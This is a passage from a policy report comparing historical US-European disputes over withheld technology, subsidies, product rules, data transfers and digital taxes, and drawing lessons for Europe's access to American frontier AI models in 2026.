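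The Europeans won the dispute, but Reagan's warning was reasonable. Europe's dependence on Russian gas became a serious weakness when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Galileo and GPS

The US armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), and anyone can use its civilian signal for free. Until May 2000 they deliberately made that signal less accurate, so that a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice, but the United States kept the ability to jam the signal in a particular region. Although it had never cut Europe off from GPS, European governments had no binding guarantee that it would not do so and no share in running the system.

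In March 2002 EU ministers approved money to develop Galileo, a civilian-run alternative to GPS. Jacques Chirac, the French president, had warned that Europe would otherwise become an American vassal. The Pentagon had already written to NATO defence ministers to object. It was especially concerned that Galileo's planned signal for governments would use the same frequencies as a new American military signal. If American forces jammed Galileo to stop an enemy from using it in a war, they would also jam their own signal.

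The EU and the United States settled their dispute over Galileo in a June 2004 agreement. The EU changed its signal so that each system's military users could operate separately, and both sides adopted a compatible civilian signal. The United States accepted Galileo, and ordinary phones now combine signals from both systems.

Galileo still took much longer than its supporters had promised. Private investors were supposed to pay about two thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and the EU had to pay instead. The first services began in December 2016, more than 14 years after the ministers' decision. By then Galileo had cost about €10 billion, which European governments spent to protect themselves against a cut-off that had never happened.

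### The cases compared

| Case | What the United States withheld | European substitute | Cost to Europe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon Act, 1946 | Nuclear weapons information | Atomic bomb in about 6 years, hydrogen bomb in about 11 | 11% of the Ministry of Supply's budget, 1946–52 | Cooperation resumed in 1958 |
| French computers, from 1964 | The fastest machines, for weapons design | None of the same class by 1976 | Nearly ten years of subsidies and public orders | The ban lost support, and Kissinger proposed an exception in 1976 |
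| Symphonie, from 1968 | Launches for commercial use | Ariane, in about 6½ years | Roughly $1 billion (1970 estimate) | Europe launched its own satellites |
| Gas pipeline, 1982 | Turbine parts and the right to use American designs | Parts already in Europe and French production | Lost access to some American technology for a few months | Reagan lifted the sanctions in under 5 months |
| GPS, until 2004 | A guarantee of service | Galileo, in over 14 years | About €10 billion by 2016 | The two systems became compatible |

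Restrictions probably lead to substitutes less often than these cases suggest, because historians write more about Ariane than about projects that governments dropped. Britain, for instance, cancelled its small satellite rocket, Black Arrow, in 1971 because American launches were cheaper.

### Lessons that apply to AI

The United States became more cooperative when Europeans could manage without it or were clearly about to. It resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, secretly helped France after France had its own nuclear weapons, and accepted Galileo once the EU had committed money to it. Other events contributed each time, so the pattern is only suggestive. It implies that even a second-best European AI model could make American officials less inclined to withhold American models.

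Conditions on use may be more common than outright refusals. NASA launched Symphonie but did not let its owners compete with Intelsat. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and several American developers forbid customers in their terms from using a model's answers to build a competing model. A European company could have reliable access to AGI for its office work and still be unable to use it to develop European AI.

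The earlier disputes also show that informal assurances are unreliable. Kissinger encouraged France to expect a computer, but American licensing officials then refused to approve it, and the conditions for satellite launches changed within four months. Negotiators seeking access to American models would need a written agreement that binds the officials who issue the licences.

### Where AI differs

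European governments could defy Reagan because the compressors were in a French factory. When Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026, France had nothing to requisition. Customers also cannot stockpile a model's answers to questions they have not yet asked. GPS is the closest parallel, since a receiver is useless without the signal. A European company would be in a position similar to Dresser France's only if it had its own copy of the model's weights.

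The speed of AI development also makes substitutes harder to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capability of frontier models doubles each year by some measure, and that a European project needs six years to reach the level the frontier had when it started. By then the frontier would be 64 times as high. Britain faced a milder version of this problem with the hydrogen bomb, but it could stop once it had a weapon powerful enough to deter an attack. A European developer could similarly stop at a model good enough for routine office work, but in cyber defence it would have to keep up with the newest models, as CII had to keep up with IBM.

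The US government controlled the nuclear secrets, the GPS satellites and NASA's launches, so it could settle disputes over them by agreement with other governments. Frontier AI models, however, belong to companies. This can help Europe because companies want to sell, as Control Data and IBM did when they pressed for permission to supply the French. But an AI version of the 1958 agreement with Britain would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to sell its best model, so Europe would need contracts with the developers as well as a promise from the US government.

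## Earlier trade disputes over subsidies, product rules and data

Europe and the United States have also spent decades arguing over policies that Europe controls, including aircraft subsidies, food safety rules, privacy law and taxes. Europe could usually keep its policy if it accepted some tariffs or offered something in return. The largest dispute, over aircraft, lasted almost 17 years before a truce and led to tariffs on $11.5 billion of goods a year.

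### Airbus and Boeing, 1992 to 2021

European governments subsidized Airbus from its creation in 1970 because no single European manufacturer could compete with Boeing. American officials objected to the subsidies. When talks broke down in 1991, the United States brought a case under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), then suspended it in return for new negotiations. The two sides signed an agreement in July 1992.

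The 1992 EU-US agreement on large civil aircraft banned subsidies for building aircraft and limited government loans for a new model to 33 per cent of its development cost. Airbus' *EU US Agreement on Large Civil Aircraft 1992* (2021) describes these loans, known as launch aid, as repayable through royalties as Airbus sold aircraft. The agreement also limited indirect help, such as government research that benefited Boeing.

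GAO, Congress's audit office, doubted that this would last. According to its report *International Trade* (1994), the agreement had no formal procedure for settling disputes, and the two sides already disagreed about what it meant. In March 1993 the EU estimated that the United States might have exceeded the limit on indirect help. In July the United States reported that its manufacturers had received no identifiable benefit. American officials also didn't know the terms of Europe's earlier loans, so they couldn't tell whether governments had made them more generous.

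Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003. Boeing's chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, and American trade officials then pressed Europe to end launch aid for Airbus. Stonecipher argued that the 1992 agreement was originally meant to help a start-up, FlightGlobal reported. On 6 October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a WTO complaint about Airbus, and the EU responded with one about Boeing. The EU also argued that the withdrawal was invalid without a year's notice, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

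The WTO eventually found that both the EU and the United States had broken its rules. In 2011 it confirmed that Airbus had received more than $18 billion in subsidised financing, which had cost Boeing over 300 sales, according to USTR's *U.S. Wins $7.5 Billion Award in Airbus Subsidies Case* (2019). The loser of a WTO case can prolong the dispute by changing its policy slightly and claiming to comply, because the winner must then prove otherwise. The EU was still claiming compliance in December 2019, when a panel rejected the claim again, according to USTR's *United States Wins for the Sixth Time in Airbus Subsidies Dispute* (2019).

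By then the United States had begun to retaliate. In October 2019 an arbitrator allowed it to impose countermeasures on goods worth up to $7.5 billion a year, and it put tariffs of 10 per cent on aircraft and 25 per cent on other goods, such as wine and cheese. A 25 per cent tariff on the full $7.5 billion would bring in less than $1.9 billion a year.

The EU got permission to retaliate a year later, in October 2020, when a WTO arbitrator set its limit at $3.99 billion a year. The illegal subsidy was a set of tax breaks from Washington state, where Boeing builds many of its aircraft, according to Thompson Hine's *WTO Arbitrator Ruling on Airbus-Boeing Dispute* (2020). The state had already repealed its main tax break for aircraft makers that spring, but the EU still imposed its tariffs in November.

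The two sides suspended all these tariffs in March 2021, at first for four months. In June they extended the suspension to five years and agreed that any government financing for large aircraft would be on market terms. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said the United States could bring its tariffs back if European support crossed "a red line" (White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by United States Trade Representative Ambassador Katherine Tai* (2021)).

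Both sides had changed their policies only partly. The changes included Washington State's repeal and Airbus's agreement in July 2020 to pay higher interest on French and Spanish loans. European governments did not give up lending to Airbus, and American agencies did not stop funding aerospace research.

### The end of the five-year truce

The Airbus-Boeing truce was due to expire in July 2026, during the wider dispute over Google and tariffs. Corlin (2026) reported in *Senior MEP fears Airbus-Boeing dispute could reignite EU-US tensions* that Bernd Lange of the European Parliament feared its end could give Trump a pretext to abandon the 2025 trade deal. But both sides left their tariffs suspended. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026) gives no end date for the EU's suspension. It says that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs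 and that the Commission can reconsider the suspension if relations change.

On 29 June the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus, the bank's largest ever to a company. The EU had backed the extension of the truce four days earlier, according to The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. Boeing asked the US government to demand a full account of the loan's terms. On 26 October Jamieson Greer, the current US Trade Representative, said his office still had no details and that the loan might violate the 2021 deal.

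The EU replied that the loan was on market terms and supported research in aviation, defence and security. A spokesperson said it was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program", according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). In the early 1990s the EU similarly argued that the ban on production subsidies covered only support for a specific aircraft. More than thirty years later, the two sides still disagree about what counts as a subsidy, and American officials still complain that they can't see the terms.

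An agreement on access to frontier AI could fail for the same reasons. For instance, if the United States promised allies access except where a model was dangerous, American officials would decide what "dangerous" meant and would hold most of the evidence. The agreement would need precise definitions, a right for allies to see that evidence and a quick way to settle disagreements.

The aircraft dispute also suggests how the United States might react if Europe built a successful AI company with public money. Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing, and the United States complained within about a year. It might challenge a European AI company much sooner, since it is already collecting objections to Europe's proposed cloud law.

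### Hormone-treated beef

American ranchers commonly give cattle growth hormones, which the EU prohibits. In January 1989 the European ban began to apply to imported beef, and the United States responded with 100 per cent tariffs on about $93 million of European goods. It lifted the tariffs in 1996, after taking the dispute to the new WTO.

In 1998 the WTO ruled on the EU's ban on hormone-treated meat. It found that the EU could choose a high level of consumer protection but had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban. In July 1999 arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at $116.8 million a year, and the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on European goods of that value, according to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. The targets included Roquefort cheese and truffles.

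In 2003 the EU amended the ban, which it said now had enough scientific support. The United States disagreed and kept its tariffs, so the EU challenged the tariffs at the WTO. In 2008 the WTO's appeal judges found they could not determine whether the amended ban was legal. The ban and the tariffs therefore stayed in place after almost 13 years of litigation.

The United States increased the pressure in January 2009 by revising its list of goods subject to tariffs, then shortened the list in March, according to the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014). In May the two sides agreed on compensation instead. USTR (2009) announced that the EU would admit 20,000 tons a year of beef from untreated cattle tariff-free, rising to 45,000 tons in the fourth year. In return, the United States would reduce its tariffs in stages, and it removed the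 last of them in 2011.

But the quota was open to other countries, and Australia and Uruguay used much of it. In 2016 American meat producers asked for new tariffs. A 2019 agreement reserved a share for the United States that would grow to 35,000 tonnes over seven years. USTR valued this share at about $420 million a year, when American duty-free beef exports were worth $150 million.

The settlement worked because American ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones at a reasonable cost. They sold more beef to the EU, which kept its safety rule but exposed its own farmers to more competition. The EU has enforced its ban on importing hormone-treated beef for almost 38 years, despite losing in court and facing retaliation.

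The EU might defend the AI Act as stubbornly as its ban on hormone-treated beef, but the beef dispute is only weak evidence for this. The American tariffs of 1999 covered only $116.8 million of European exports, and the current American threats cover far more. A rancher can also keep a separate herd for Europe, while few developers would train a separate frontier model. Compensation would be harder to design too, because lower European tariffs on American farm products might please the US government but wouldn't help AI companies such as OpenAI.

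### Transfers of personal data

EU law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it remains adequately protected there. In 2000 the Commission accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbor, under which American companies could promise to follow European privacy principles. These promises could not bind American intelligence agencies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data those agencies collected from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States.

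The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. The Commission and the United States agreed on a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in July 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) gives the same basic reason for both judgments: American surveillance did not meet European standards, and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it.

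Data kept flowing after both judgments because companies could use standard contracts that the Commission had approved, though these were legally risky. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers. Meta never had to stop, because the current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July, before the deadline.

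The United States made the main concession, as the EU did not change its privacy law. In October 2022 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and created a special court to review complaints. But the change was modest, since the agencies kept their main surveillance powers and a later president can withdraw the order.

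The framework remains in force. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, the French politician who later called the order against Anthropic a "kill switch". According to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025), American protections need only be "substantially equivalent" to European ones. Latombe appealed in October 2025, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

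No government wanted this dispute. Companies and officials on both sides tried to keep the data flowing, but individuals could challenge each agreement in court, and the judges did not have to accept a political compromise. The same could happen with AI, because a Commission promise to the United States to read the AI Act leniently would not bind EU courts.

The pending case could also affect access to AI. When a European hospital sends patient records to a model on an American server, it transfers personal data. If the court annulled the framework, the hospital might have to use a server in Europe or go back to the standard contracts. European law could interrupt the use of American AI even when the US government is willing to supply it.

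### Digital services taxes, 2019 to 2021

Large technology companies can earn a lot in a country while paying most of their tax elsewhere. In July 2019 France introduced a 3 per cent tax on revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and some sales of user data. Companies owed it even if they made no profit. The tax applied only to companies with at least €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France, and most of those were American.

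The Trump administration opened a Section 301 investigation that month. In December it concluded that the tax was discriminatory and proposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on $2.4 billion of French goods. France postponed collection for most of 2020 while the two countries looked for a solution at the OECD. In July 2020 the United States chose a smaller penalty, a 25 per cent tariff on $1.3 billion of goods such as handbags and cosmetics, but delayed it for six months.

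France resumed collecting the tax in December. In January 2021, the US government suspended the tariffs just as they were due to begin. In June the Biden administration announced tariffs on about $2 billion of goods from six other countries with similar taxes, including Austria, Italy, Spain and Britain, but immediately suspended those too.

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed at the OECD to change how they divided the right to tax large multinationals. Later that month France, Austria, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed with the United States that they could keep their digital services taxes until the new system began, with credits for companies that had paid too much. The United States dropped its tariffs without collecting any.

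The settlement depended on the governments' promise to replace digital taxes with part of the OECD deal. That part never took effect, so the 2021 agreement only postponed the dispute. France still had its tax less than five years later, in June 2026, when Trump threatened French wine again.

### Who changed their policy

| Dispute | Retaliation | Who changed policy | Position in early December 2026 |
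|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft subsidies, 2004–2021 | Limits of $7.5 billion (United States) and $4 billion (EU) a year | Both, in part | Tariffs suspended, with a new argument over a loan |
| Hormone-treated beef, 1989–2009 | Tariffs on $93 million, later $116.8 million, of goods | The EU opened a quota but kept its ban | Settled |
| Data transfers, since 2013 | None | The United States restricted its surveillance somewhat | Third framework in force, appeal apparently pending |
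| Digital taxes, 2019–2021 | Threats, but no tariffs | France delayed collection but kept its tax | Reopened by Trump |

The EU and its members kept most of the policies that the United States objected to. But in the earlier disputes over nuclear secrets, computers and satellite launches, the United States controlled what Europe wanted, so Europeans had to build a substitute, accept conditions or wait for American policy to change. Europe could keep its beef rule by accepting American tariffs on its exports, but it had no comparable way to get an unrestricted launch for the Symphonie satellite.

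Disputes over the AI Act resemble those over beef and data, in which Europe controls access to its own market, while disputes over frontier models resemble the cases of withheld technology. The EU's record of keeping its rules is therefore weak evidence of how well it could resist being cut off from frontier models. The American record of tolerating those rules may not be a good guide either, if the United States starts to restrict access to models as a punishment for them.

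### What made settlement possible

Domestic lobbying explains why several of these disputes started and returned. Boeing pressed for action in 2004 and again in 2026, and American meat producers reopened the beef dispute in 2016. But lobbying does not explain the data dispute, in which the largest companies wanted an agreement and a law student helped to overturn two agreements. It also does not explain very well why disputes ended, since Boeing and Airbus had as much to gain from favourable rules in 2021 as in 2004.

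A common rival may have helped the two sides reach agreements. In June 2021 Biden presented the aircraft truce partly as a way to counter unfair Chinese practices (Biden (2021), in *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. on Agreement*). In March 2022 the two sides announced the outline of the present data framework, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, although they had been negotiating for more than a year. But the United States and the EU imposed their aircraft tariffs in 2019 and 2020, when China was already testing a large airliner. According to GAO, both sides saw Japan, Russia and China as potential competitors in aircraft in the early 1990s, and this did not save the 1992 agreement.

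The cost of retaliation is more consistent with the aircraft dispute, which continued for the roughly 13 months when only the United States had tariffs in place. The two sides reached a truce within four months of the EU imposing its own. The beef dispute also fits this explanation, because retaliation against $116.8 million of exports was too small to change EU policy but large enough to make a quota worth negotiating. In the data dispute, an interruption to data flows would have hurt businesses on both sides, so both governments had a reason to keep replacing the framework.

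Changes of president may also explain the timing. The beef settlement came four months after Barack Obama took office, and the aircraft and digital tax settlements came during Joe Biden's first year. New presidents may find it easier to abandon a predecessor's dispute, and Biden wanted better relations with allies. The pandemic had also badly damaged the aircraft industry by 2021. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, but settlements seem most likely when both sides are losing money and neither has to admit defeat.

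This suggests that in a dispute over AI, the EU would get better terms if it could impose costs on the United States early. The 1982 pipeline dispute supports this, since American manufacturers were also losing orders because of Reagan's sanctions. But while computing power is scarce, American developers could replace many of the European customers they lost in a dispute over frontier models, so most of the pressure to settle would fall on Europe.

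### Years of litigation and months between models

In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after the first, limited release of GPT-5.6. At that pace, a company would release about 88 models during a dispute as long as the one over aircraft, and 12 during one as long as the digital tax dispute, which took a little over two years. By the time a court ruled on access to a particular model, customers would probably all want a newer one.

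A legal victory could also come too late to undo the harm. The WTO normally allows the winner to retaliate from the time of the ruling, but does not compensate it for earlier losses. This is tolerable for beef, because a rancher who lost sales last year can still make new ones next year. But an early lead in AGI could keep growing even after the restriction ended.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction costs European companies €10 billion a year until a ruling ends it after five years. If the losses end with the restriction, they total €50 billion. If American rivals have meanwhile won customers who never return, European companies might keep losing €10 billion a year, and 15 years after the restriction began they would have lost €150 billion. A quota like the one for beef could make up for some of the lost money, but it would not restore their market position.

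The Airbus case shows that an early advantage can outlast a ruling against the subsidies that helped create it. According to USTR, the WTO's first panel and its appeal judges agreed that "without the subsidies, Airbus would not have existed". By 2011, when the appeal judges ruled, Airbus was the world's largest maker of airliners by deliveries. The United States eventually won the right to impose tariffs, but these could not reverse forty years of growth. The delay benefited Europe, whereas a similar delay in a dispute over AGI would probably benefit the United States.

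WTO procedures have also become less reliable. The WTO's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. The United States also says that WTO panels cannot review its national security claims. Europe would need a faster arrangement for AI, for example one that kept hospitals and cyber defenders connected to AI services while officials negotiated access for other users.

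### Why most of these disputes stayed contained

None of the four disputes came close to ending the alliance, and the two sides continued to cooperate on intelligence and defence throughout. The aircraft dispute involved $11.5 billion of goods, less than 2 per cent of trade in goods between the two sides in 2019. The United States never collected its tariffs over digital taxes, and companies went on transferring data after both Schrems judgments.

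The same pattern has mostly held in 2026. On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation over European fines on Google. Six days later, the European Commission extended the suspension of its tariffs on American goods, according to its *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against United States* (2026). Neither side has reimposed its aircraft tariffs, despite the argument over the Airbus loan.

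Trade disputes may be harder to contain now because the Trump administration links them, whereas earlier governments kept them apart. Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, reports that the loan to Airbus could endanger the wider trade deal as well as the aircraft truce. The administration could also tax European aircraft under Section 232, a national security law that does not require a WTO ruling. On 9 July it ordered negotiations over imported aircraft and engines under that law, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces Negotiations Based on Section 232* (2026).

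Whether disputes over AGI stay contained may depend on how long the first developer keeps its lead. If competitors catch up within months, European customers can switch suppliers and losses will be limited, as they were in most of these disputes. Quotas, tariffs and slow negotiations could then be enough to manage a dispute. If the lead lasts, a European government may lose more while waiting for a ruling than any settlement could recover.
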